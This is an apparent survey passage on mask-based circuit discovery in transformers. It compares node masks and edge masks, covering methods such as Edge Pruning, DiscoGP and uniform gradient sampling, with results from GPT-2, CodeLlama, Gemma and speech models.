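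Another model learned two tasks that shared one variable. Deleting the neurons for the shared variable cut accuracy on both tasks to about 4%. Deleting the neurons for the variable that only the first task used left accuracy at 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, so the separation was far from complete.

In GPT-2 small, the method located the subject's grammatical number in neurons in the attention block of layer 6. Deleting those neurons made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting equally large random sets of other neurons did not. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found no circuit for subject-verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues warn that such a failure is not evidence that the model lacks the computation.

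### Every edge between kept nodes stays

Circuit probing covers one block, whereas a node mask covers the whole graph. Rounding the mask leaves a list of kept nodes. Each kept node sends its output to every later node, because the formula above uses the same $z_i$ for every node that reads that output. To compare node circuits with ACDC's edge circuits, Conmy and colleagues therefore counted every edge between two kept nodes, even though subnetwork probing had not tested those edges individually.

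Take ten nodes, one in each of ten successive layers, and suppose that the behaviour needs only a chain: the first feeds the second, the second feeds the third, and so on. The chain has nine edges. Keeping all ten nodes implies

$$\frac{10\cdot 9}{2}=45$$

edges, 36 of which the behaviour does not need. No setting of the node mask gives the chain alone, because the only way to drop a surplus edge is to drop one of its two nodes, and that breaks the chain. The mask can pick out $2^{10}=1{,}024$ subgraphs, while the 45 edges allow $2^{45}$, about 35 trillion. The gap widens with the number of nodes, since the implied edges grow with its square and the chain grows in step with it. If the ten nodes are attention heads in GPT-2 small, with separate query, key and value inputs, the count triples to 135.

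The surplus edges don't necessarily make the circuit less faithful. All 45 edges are active in the full model, so leaving the surplus ones in place often keeps the circuit closer to it. But they make the explanation worse, because it no longer separates the route that carries the behaviour from the 36 surplus edges. A node mask also has no good option if the fourth node's output improves the fifth node's computation but disrupts the ninth's, because it has to keep or remove both connections. An edge mask can keep the first and remove the second.

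*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) measures how large the surplus can be. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small with node masks, then pruned edges among the remaining nodes. On IOI, the node circuit implied 6.6% of the model's edges, and edge pruning cut this to 2.9%. On a task about gendered pronouns, where the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", the share fell from 4.8% to 1.2%. KL divergence from the full model barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.626 on IOI and from 0.351 to 0.371 on pronouns. By this measure, more than half of the implied edges on IOI and three quarters on pronouns were unnecessary, though accuracy on IOI fell slightly, from 98.4% to 96.1%.

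### From blocks down to neurons

Node masks can reveal a more detailed circuit if they are applied to smaller nodes. In GPT-2 small, each attention head has 64 output coordinates and each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a behaviour may need only some of them. Edge masks become computationally demanding at this scale because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, whereas node masks need only one value per node.

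Haider and colleagues train masks at several levels in one run. Each layer of GPT-2 small gets one mask value for its attention block, one for its MLP block and one for each of its 12 heads. It also gets 768 values for individual attention neurons, 3,072 for the MLP's hidden neurons and 768 for the MLP's outputs. The whole model has about 55,000 mask values, compared with 124.5 million weights. The clean and corrupted prompts go through the model side by side, and each value mixes their activations as in Conmy and colleagues' version.

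The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{KL}} + L_{\text{task}}) + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0),$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the full model. The task term is $\max(0,\; m-(\ell_{\text{right}}-\ell_{\text{wrong}}))$. It penalises the circuit whenever the logit of the right answer, $\ell_{\text{right}}$, fails to exceed that of the wrong one, $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$, by a margin $m$.

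Like a loss on labels, this second term can reward the circuit for outperforming the full model, and only the KL term counteracts this.

With a plain sum as the penalty, the tens of thousands of neurons would outweigh the 24 blocks. Haider and colleagues therefore scale the penalty within each level to lie between 0 and 1 before combining the levels, so the only setting to tune is $\lambda$. They used values between 0.7 and 0.95. In GPT-2, performance held up until $\lambda$ reached about 0.975 and then fell sharply.

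After training, a part is kept if its mask value is more likely than not to be nonzero. This cut-off is lenient. By the formulas for the hard concrete distribution, it keeps parts whose noise-free mask value is above about 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove many of them. If a block or head is removed, everything inside it is removed too. Otherwise, a neuron could count as kept even though its block passes on only the corrupted activation.

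In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" and should complete it with a later year.

| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Hidden MLP neurons kept (of 36,864) | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 0.466 |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 0.337 |
| Greater-than | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 0.048 |

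A mask with one value per MLP could only have kept or dropped each of these blocks whole. On the greater-than task, the six remaining MLPs together retain less than a fifth of their hidden neurons. These circuits are much finer than a list of heads and MLPs, but several thousand neurons are still too many for a person to study one at a time.

Haider and colleagues conclude that MLPs dominate the computation on IOI, since several layers keep their MLP and lose all their attention heads. Wang and colleagues had explained the same behaviour entirely in terms of attention heads. The two accounts may be compatible. If a neuron survives, replacing its output with the corrupted one would have increased the loss by more than it reduced the penalty. This doesn't tell us what the neuron contributes, and the number of surviving components is a poor measure of which kind matters most.

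Because the method has so few values to train, it also runs on larger models. On a single GPU with 40 GB of memory, Haider and colleagues found IOI circuits that kept 58 of 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B and about 9% of the heads in Llama 3.1-8B. The MLPs were harder to remove, and roughly 70% of the MLP blocks in the 8B model remained.

### Neurons, means and set operations

In their string-editing experiments, Mondorf and colleagues mask single outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, not whole heads or blocks. The model has six encoder layers, which read the input string, and six decoder layers, which write the output. They replace each removed activation with its mean over examples of the same operation, using one mean for all token positions, so the method doesn't need a corrupted version of each input.

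The circuits for copying, echoing, swapping, shifting, reversing and dropping the second of two strings each kept between 13% and 16% of the activations. The share was 20% for repeating a string, 28% for dropping the first of two strings, 34% for appending and 39% for prepending. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that harder operations use more of the model. The model is also least accurate on appending and prepending, at about 84%, so the large circuits could reflect the model having learned a messy computation.

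Within the decoder, the copy circuit is concentrated, as one would expect, in the cross-attention modules, which bring in information from the encoder. These modules kept between 17% and 42% of their activations, while ten of the decoder's twelve other modules kept 3% or less. The masks also selected noticeably different neurons when the replacement values were zeros instead of means, even in cases where the circuit remained highly faithful.

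Since a node circuit is a set of nodes, researchers can combine two circuits by taking their union. In one test, the task is to echo a string, which means copying it and then writing its last symbol again. The circuit for repeating a string solves 6% of echo problems, the circuit for reversing solves none, and their union solves 78%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of modular structure in the model. But the union also restores every edge between the two circuits, and neither mask had those edges during training. Some of the new ability could come from them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

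### Features as nodes

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so even a short list of neurons may be hard to interpret. Masks can instead be applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trains masks over such features in Google's Gemma 9B.

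This method uses only four autoencoders in the whole model, about ten layers apart, whereas earlier work placed three in every layer. Each one rewrites the entire residual stream at its depth, so everything that later layers receive passes through the masked features. The prompts follow fixed templates, so every token position gets its own mask, and a removed feature takes its mean value at that position. A feature for "this is Python code" can therefore be removed without harm on a coding task, because its mean equals its usual value. Training matches the circuit's logit difference to the full model's.

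One of the resulting circuits has fewer than 20 features and recovers 95% of the model's performance. A circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause has 55 features. On every task, the learned masks recovered more performance with fewer features than integrated gradients, which scores each feature separately. This is probably because a feature can score highly in the full model but be useless in the circuit if the circuit leaves out the later features that pass on its information.

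The researchers used one circuit to predict a mistake Gemma would make. When Gemma predicts the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, it relies mainly on features that respond to any repeated token to detect whether the name is there. The researchers wrote a dictionary in which the name appeared as a value instead of a key, so looking it up should produce an error. Gemma gave 66% probability to a digit and 8% to the start of the error message, which is good evidence that the features matter in the full model.

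These counts are not comparable with counts of heads or neurons, because about ten layers of Gemma run between one autoencoder and the next with every head and MLP in place. A circuit of 20 features is therefore a small set of intermediate representations joined by a very large amount of unexamined computation. The researchers acknowledge that the method finds what information matters but not where the model computes it. In IOI, each name needs its own feature in all four autoencoders just to be carried through the model, which makes the circuits large. The masks do not find edges either. When a reader asked where the arrows in the diagrams came from, the researchers replied that the arrows only indicated the direction of attention in the architecture.

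### Models with few edges to begin with

The implied edges would matter less if the model had few edges. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by changing the model instead of the mask. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

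Their nodes are as small as possible: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single points where a component reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They train the masks with a form of straight-through gradient and fix each removed node's activation at its mean over all the pretraining data. For each of 20 simple tasks, they look for the smallest circuit that brings the task loss down to 0.15.

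At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than those in dense models. The smallest are tiny by the standards of this literature. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. That is fewer edges than a chain of 12 nodes would need, because only weights count as edges, and information also travels along the residual stream and between tokens without passing through a weight. A circuit that distinguishes nested lists from flat ones has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Gao and colleagues understood its algorithm well enough to predict a failure. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly.

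Gao and colleagues edited these example circuits by hand after training the masks. They removed nodes that had survived pruning but had almost no effect, spending about a day on each circuit they interpreted. For the list task they sometimes also merged redundant nodes into one and rescaled it, which a mask with values of 0 and 1 cannot do. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the approach does not carry over to the largest language models. Although each node has few weights, Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal and that they pruned nodes for computational simplicity.

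## Masks on edges

With a node mask, every later node receives the same mixture of a node's clean and corrupted output. With an edge mask, each of them can receive a different mixture. As before, let $a_i$ be node $i$'s output in the current run and $a'_i$ its output on the corrupted twin. If $z_{ij}$ is the mask value of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, the input to node $j$ is

$$x_j=\sum_{i}\big(z_{ij}\,a_i+(1-z_{ij})\,a'_i\big),$$

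where the sum runs over all earlier nodes with an edge to $j$. When every $z_{ij}$ is 0 or 1, this is the formula Hanna and colleagues use to ablate edges.

The gradient for an edge is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ij}}=(a_i-a'_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j},$$

and the gradient for a node mask is the sum of these terms over all the nodes that read from $i$. If a node's clean output helps one later node as much as it disrupts another, the two terms cancel and a node mask gets no signal from them, while the two edge masks get opposite signals.

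### A separate input for every node

An ordinary transformer cannot run this computation because its residual stream is a single running sum, from which a later node cannot remove an earlier node's output. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore replace the stream with a list of all earlier outputs, which they call a disentangled residual stream, and each node adds up its own input from the list. The corrupted outputs come from one run of the full model on the corrupted prompt.

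In GPT-2 small, the list grows to 157 outputs: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The model then needs 445 separate inputs, three for each head, one for each MLP and one for the logits. In an ordinary run, all the heads in a layer share an input, so there are only 25. The mask values take up almost no memory, but the training code must store many more vectors per token for the backward pass.

The number of masks also grows quickly. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) count the edges in a model with $B$ blocks of $H$ heads each:

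$$\underbrace{(H+1)B+1}_{\text{into the logits}}+\sum_{i=0}^{B-1}\Big(\underbrace{3H\,[(H+1)i+1]}_{\text{into the heads}}+\underbrace{(H+1)i+1+H}_{\text{into the MLP}}\Big).$$

Each head input in block $i$ can read from the embedding and from the $H+1$ nodes in every earlier block, and the MLP can also read from the heads in its own block. GPT-2 small has 31,320 edges into head inputs, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output, or 32,491 in total. In large models, most edges go into the heads, and the total is roughly $\tfrac{3}{2}H^2B^2$. The total therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes. Wei and colleagues call this growth quartic because doubling both the heads per block and the number of blocks gives 16 times as many edges. CodeLlama-13B, with 40 blocks of 40 heads, has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small.

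Haider and colleagues masked nodes when working with single neurons because of this growth. In GPT-2 small, a mask on every pair of hidden MLP neurons in different layers would need more than 600 million values, about five times the number of weights in the model.

Each training step updates every mask value, so the number of steps does not have to grow with the number of edges. A typical run on GPT-2 small took Bhaskar and colleagues about 45 minutes on one GPU.

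### Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, trains hard concrete masks on the edges. Its loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus the self-adjusting penalty for a target size. The method also has a second set of masks, with one value $z_i$ per node, and the forward pass uses the product

$$\tilde z_{ij}=z_{ij}\,z_i.$$

They added the node values because high sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and lowering its single node value weakens them all at once. The node values can only remove edges, so the size penalty in the basic method covers only the edge masks. Their settings for GPT-2 nevertheless include a node target of about 0.7. For CodeLlama they added an explicit penalty on the node masks, which had given sparser circuits in trial runs on a smaller Llama model.

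Earlier studies had scored circuits on the prompts used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing, with 200 for training and 36,084 for testing on IOI. Edge Pruning was about as faithful as ACDC and EAP at low sparsity, and slightly better at high sparsity, on the pronoun task and on IOI with a single sentence template. It was clearly better on greater-than and on IOI with 30 templates. On IOI with 30 templates, its circuit of about 390 edges (98.8% removed) was as faithful as ACDC's circuit of about 1,040 edges (96.8% removed). Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that the simpler tasks hide the weaknesses of methods that judge edges one at a time.

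They also varied the number of training prompts for the 30-template task, with every method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 400 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

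Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with the size of the dataset because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts. With 200 prompts, EAP is about 130 times faster. The KL scores favour Edge Pruning somewhat because it trains directly on KL divergence, which plain EAP cannot use as a loss. But Edge Pruning's circuits also performed better on the tasks themselves, measured by the gap between right and wrong answers.

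To check the circuits against the full model, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each circuit edge from the circuit and, separately, from the model, and measured how much the output changed. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, and the two effects were almost linearly related. Some other edges had a small effect in the circuit and none in the model, possibly because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. They advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

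The tool Tracr compiles programs into transformers whose true circuits are known. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits for two programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x's. These compiled models have only two or three layers, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works on trained networks.

Faithful circuits in GPT-2 are still hard to read. The paper's diagrams show only very sparse circuits, because the more faithful ones have too many edges to draw. The pronoun circuit it shows keeps about 70 edges, with 99.79% removed, and picks the right pronoun only 55% of the time.

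### A circuit in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on a larger model, CodeLlama-13B, using true-or-false problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". The model got 82% right when the prompt contained an instruction, and 89.25% when it contained three solved examples. To find out whether the model solves the problems the same way in both cases, they trained one edge mask on each kind of prompt.

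The instruction circuit kept 1,041 of 3.87 million edges and got 79.25% of its problems right. The circuit for prompts with examples kept 1,464 edges and got 87.25% right. These accuracies are close to the full model's, but the circuits gave a different answer from the model on about one problem in ten. Comparing accuracies alone would miss this disagreement, because problems that only the circuits get right must offset some of their new errors.

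The two circuits share 653 edges, whereas two random sets of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. Each circuit also reaches about 75% accuracy on the other kind of prompt. The shared edges alone reach 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a common mechanism explains much of the behaviour in both settings. The evidence supports this, but the differences between the circuits are harder to interpret because they trained one mask per setting, and two runs on the same prompts would probably not have chosen exactly the same edges either.

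Each of these runs took 32 H100 GPUs about 35 hours, or around 1,100 GPU-hours per circuit. The search therefore scales to a model of this size, but interpreting the resulting circuit by hand does not yet. In a circuit of more than a thousand edges, Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part, a pair of heads that seem to evaluate expressions of the form "a and b". They hypothesize that the first head attends from the operator back to "a", and that the second attends from "b" to the operator and uses the first head's output there.

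### DiscoGP: weights and edges together

An edge mask leaves the inside of each head and MLP intact. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) combines edge masks with masks on single weights in a method called DiscoGP. Both kinds of mask use the Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through gradient. Removed edges contribute zero, so the method needs no corrupted prompts or second set of stored activations. The input to node $j$ is $\sum_i z_{ij}\,a_i$.

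Let $m$ be the full set of masks, $1-m$ the reversed masks that keep exactly what $m$ removes, $\hat y$ the full model's own answer to prompt $x$, and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ the possible answers. The loss is

$$-\sum_x\log p_m(\hat y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda_c\sum_x\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log p_{1-m}(y_k\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_s\,S,$$

where $S$ is the average keep probability of the weights plus that of the edges.

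The first term rewards the circuit for giving the model's own answer, so the circuit isn't rewarded for correcting the model's mistakes. However, it can become much more confident than the model without a penalty. In an earlier version of the paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), Yu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task.

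The second term encourages completeness and is smallest when the network without the circuit gives every answer the same probability. If the model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task and the mask finds only one, the rest of the network can still do the task, so this term pushes the mask to include both. The term is a weaker test than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which covers every subset of the circuit.

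The published results for GPT-2 small include IOI, questions about facts, and grammar tasks in which the model must choose the right noun or pronoun, such as "sketch" rather than "sketches" after "Raymond is selling this". The table gives accuracy in percent under zero ablation, followed by the shares of weights and edges that DiscoGP kept.

| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edge masks | Weight masks | DiscoGP | Weights kept | Edges kept |
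|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 51.6 | 58.3 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 1.79% | 2.03% |
| Facts | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 2.77% | 2.91% |
| Pronoun number | 81.0 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 1.36% | 1.94% |
| Noun number | 85.3 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.19% | 1.92% |
| Noun number after an adjective | 82.4 | 83.5 | 50.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 0.52% | 5.71% |

DiscoGP had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on every task, but weight masks alone always came within two points of it, so most of the accuracy does not depend on the edge masks. Adding edge masks mainly simplifies the graph. On IOI, the 2024 version reports that weight masks alone left 93.6% of the nodes in use, compared with 17.3% for DiscoGP. On questions about facts, even DiscoGP used 80.8% of the nodes, so a circuit can have few edges and still include most of the model's nodes.

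The low scores for ACDC and EAP are partly due to the test. Both methods chose their edges using corrupted activations, and zero ablation then removed information that those edges had never had to supply. The edge-mask column also needs caution, because Yu and colleagues label it with the name of Bhaskar and colleagues' method, but its accuracy, KL divergence and edge count on IOI are identical to those in the 2024 version for DiscoGP with the weight masks switched off.

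The methods' completeness scores differ much less than their accuracy scores. On IOI, removing DiscoGP's circuit left the model with 49.2% accuracy, which is close to guessing between two names. Removing ACDC's circuit left it with 50.6%, even though that circuit could not do the task on its own. Under zero ablation, it seems that deleting a few per cent of the edges often breaks the model, whether or not those edges make up a complete circuit.

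*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 study, uses DiscoGP with edge masks only, because this keeps the graph manageable.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson changed the gradient estimate instead of the loss. Training should raise an edge's keep probability $\pi$ if completely removing the edge would increase the loss. Estimating that effect by sampling a zero or one for every edge and comparing the losses is noisy, because most of the variation comes from the thousands of other edges. Training the mask values directly avoids this noise but tends to leave them stuck between zero and one.

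Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) relies on the fact that the total change in a function is its average slope times the distance covered. For an edge with mask value $z$, and with all other edges fixed,

$$L(z=1)-L(z=0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,dz=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right].$$

The gradient at a uniformly random value of $z$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect of removing the edge completely. Suppose the loss is 0.1 with the edge and 0.5 without it, and nearly all the change happens while $z$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The gradient at $z=1$ is close to zero, so the edge would look unimportant if we measured the gradient only there, but the average gradient over the whole range is $-0.4$.

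If every edge had a fractional value at the same time, the network would be far from any real subnetwork. Li and Janson therefore give only some edges a uniform draw. With $w=\pi(1-\pi)$, the mask value is

- a uniform draw between 0 and 1 with probability $w$,
- exactly 1 with probability $\pi-w/2$,
- exactly 0 with probability $1-\pi-w/2$.

The average mask value is then $\pi$. At $\pi=0.5$, a quarter of the draws are fractional, compared with about two thirds for the standard hard concrete distribution at its midpoint. At $\pi=0.99$, about 1% are fractional. Each prompt in a batch gets its own draw, and only the fractional draws contribute to the update from the task loss. As with clipping in the hard concrete distribution, edges that are nearly settled therefore get few updates.

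In Li and Janson's experiments on GPT-2 small, UGS found circuits with a lower KL divergence at any given size than ACDC, EAP or hard concrete masks on edges. This held for IOI and greater-than and for all four kinds of ablation they tried. When ablating with corrupted activations, one UGS circuit for IOI had 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges. The comparison with hard concrete masks is the most informative because both methods train masks on the same edges, but it did not include Bhaskar and colleagues' full method with its node masks and size target.

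When Li and Janson train the replacement constants along with the masks, they use one constant per node, so every later node that loses its edge from that node receives the same value. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, learned constants gave a KL divergence 32% lower than corrupted activations, 62% lower than means and 88% lower than resampling.

The choice of replacement also affected how good the hand-found IOI circuit looked. With learned constants, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower than that of the hand-found circuit. With the other replacements, trained circuits with fewer edges had a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-found circuit is close to optimal for its size, and that the other replacements make it look worse because the removed parts insert false information.

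### Starting from attribution scores

Mask training usually starts without any information about which edges matter, although attribution patching can roughly rank the edges in a few passes. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method first. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for a competition based on the MIB benchmark.

They ranked the edges within each layer by the size of their EAP-IG scores and converted the ranks into keep probabilities, scaled so that the average matched a chosen starting density of 5% or 10%. They then inverted the hard concrete formulas to find the parameter that gives each edge its probability. Starting from these parameters, they trained for 1,000 steps, a third as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used on GPT-2.

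The benchmark ranks edges by signed scores, but a mask value has no sign. For GPT-2, Mondorf and colleagues took the sign from the gradient of their metric with respect to the trained mask. For the other model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, they reused the signs from EAP-IG.

The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes and averages two metrics across them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuit scores better on the task, and 1 corresponds to the full model. The circuit-model difference (CMD) measures how far the circuit's score is from the full model's, so lower is better.

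| Method | CPR, GPT-2 on IOI | CPR, Qwen on IOI | CPR, Qwen on multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average with three EAP variants | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Training the masks raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.75, but nearly all of the gain came from GPT-2 on IOI. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, so the increase did not make them more faithful. CMD, which measures faithfulness better, did not improve. Mondorf and colleagues had chosen their settings to minimise CMD minus CPR, which rewards circuits for overshooting the model.

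The results don't show how much the warm start itself helped, because the entry compares warm-started edge pruning only with EAP-IG and with combinations of methods, not with edge pruning from ordinary starting values.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses the scores more strictly. Attribution patching first selects a promising subgraph, and edge pruning then searches only within it. This search is reportedly 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness. The risk is that an edge rejected in the first stage cannot be restored, whereas a warm start leaves every edge trainable.

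### Circuits in speech models

In 2026, Wei and colleagues applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. Neither model outputs words or labels, so each task needs an added classifier. The researchers trained a one-layer classifier on the frozen model and compared its accuracy with the masked network's. As a control, they trained masks on a network with random weights and a random classifier.

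| Task | Model | Full model | Circuit | Circuit in random network | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (15 classes) | HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 | 3.3% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 0.6% |
| Consonants (24 classes) | HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 | 7.0% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 | 0.9% |
| Spoken keywords | HuBERT | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 3.1% |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 1.6% |

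The edge counts are for the circuits in the trained models. These circuits also kept 2.7% to 7.6% of the weights. Because they outperform the circuits in random networks, Wei and colleagues conclude that the masks recover computation learned in training. The gap partly supports that claim, but a mask on a random network recognised vowels far better than the full Wav2Vec 2.0 with its trained classifier, so the masks must have supplied much of the ability. A circuit that scores 30 points higher than its own model is better understood as a new classifier built from the model's parts than as a description of what the model does.

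Memory was the main practical obstacle. HuBERT with edge masks did not fit on a 24 GB GPU. Wei and colleagues noticed that trained masks removed most edges from early layers into the queries and keys of later ones, so they let the query, key and value inputs read only from the current and previous blocks. The MLPs could still read from everything before them. For a model of GPT-2 small's shape, their formula gives about 12,400 edges instead of 32,491.

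The effect on accuracy was mixed. Vowel accuracy fell from 89.2% to 84.5% in HuBERT and rose from 85.6% to 90.0% in Wav2Vec 2.0. Restricting the MLPs in the same way lowered accuracy much more, with HuBERT's consonant accuracy dropping to 8.3%. The shortcut saves memory by ruling out long-range edges into attention heads in advance, so it would miss any circuit that depends on those edges.

In *CircuitTree*, the same researchers (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) tried to build a new system out of circuits. They trained 39 circuits in HuBERT, each detecting one vowel or consonant. Taking the union of two circuits worked badly, because parts that one circuit needed could disrupt the other, and because some circuits kept 2% to 3% of the weights and others 15% to 20%, so the denser one dominated. They instead rescaled the masks and merged them one matrix at a time, accepting a merge only if every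 detector stayed within 0.02 of its original F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy. The merged system transcribed 64.8% of two-sound syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when the 39 circuits ran separately.

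## Node-wise and edge-wise masks compared

Nobody knows for certain which circuit a trained language model uses for a behaviour, so no single experiment can settle whether node masks or edge masks find circuits better. Researchers have tested the methods against circuits worked out by hand, circuits built into small models, and the full model's output, which requires no reference circuit.

### Scoring a method against a reference circuit

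Two rates describe how well a method recovers a reference circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method keeps. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Keeping every edge makes both rates 1, and keeping none makes both 0, so neither rate means much without the other.

Each value of the penalty weight $\lambda$ gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for a random ranking of the edges. If a method gives every edge its own score, the AUC is the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it.

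A method can have a high AUC and still return a circuit that consists mostly of wrong edges, because the reference circuit is a small part of the graph. The IOI reference that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 of the model's 32,923 edges. A false positive rate of 5% would add about 1,600 wrong edges, more than the reference circuit contains.

An AUC well below 0.5 may mean that the sweep found few useful circuits, not that the method preferred the wrong edges. A sweep gives a limited number of points, and Conmy and colleagues joined them with pessimistic steps, which hold the true positive rate at its lower value until the next point. Under this rule, a sweep that produced only the empty circuit and the full graph would get an AUC of 0.

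Researchers score a node mask at the edge level by counting every edge between two kept nodes. In the earlier example of a ten-node chain, a node mask that picks exactly the right nodes also includes 36 wrong edges. If the whole model has 20 nodes in successive layers, with 190 possible edges, the mask's false positive rate is $36/181$, or about 20%. If the sweep produced only this circuit, the empty one and the full graph, the edge-level AUC would be 0.80, while the node-level AUC would be 1.

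### Circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues compared node-wise subnetwork probing (SP) with ACDC on three language tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. The tasks were IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, and Python docstring completion in a four-layer attention-only model. The objective for both methods was to minimise the KL divergence from the full model.

| Task | Ablation | SP, edge AUC | ACDC, edge AUC | SP, node AUC | ACDC, node AUC |
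|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Corrupted | 0.823 | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| | Zero | 0.486 | 0.539 | 0.605 | 0.458 |
| Greater-than | Corrupted | 0.806 | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.890 |
| | Zero | 0.163 | 0.701 | 0.134 | 0.887 |
| Docstrings | Corrupted | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.950 |
| | Zero | 0.428 | 0.906 | 0.420 | 0.837 |

With corrupted activations, ACDC was ahead on every task, but never by more than about 0.06. With zero ablation, SP did badly on every task, while ACDC did badly only on IOI. A likely reason is that the mask must then keep nodes that only supply constants, which circuits found by hand leave out. It is less clear why ACDC did so much better on greater-than and docstrings.

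Which method scores higher also depends on the loss. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own measure, such as the logit difference for IOI, ACDC's edge-level AUC on greater-than fell from 0.853 to 0.461, while SP's stayed at about 0.81. On IOI, ACDC's fell from 0.869 to 0.589 and SP's from 0.823 to 0.707. With these measures, SP had slightly better node-level scores than ACDC on all three tasks.

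One objection to the comparison is that it scores SP, a node method, on implied edges against ACDC, an edge method. Node-level scores remove this handicap, and Conmy and colleagues consider them fairer to SP. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, switching to node-level scores narrows ACDC's lead from 0.046 to 0.038 on IOI and from 0.045 to 0.022 on docstrings, but widens it from 0.047 to 0.063 on greater-than. Implied edges therefore explain only a small part of the difference. The experiment didn't train SP with a mask on edges, so the node-level scores can't show how well that would have worked.

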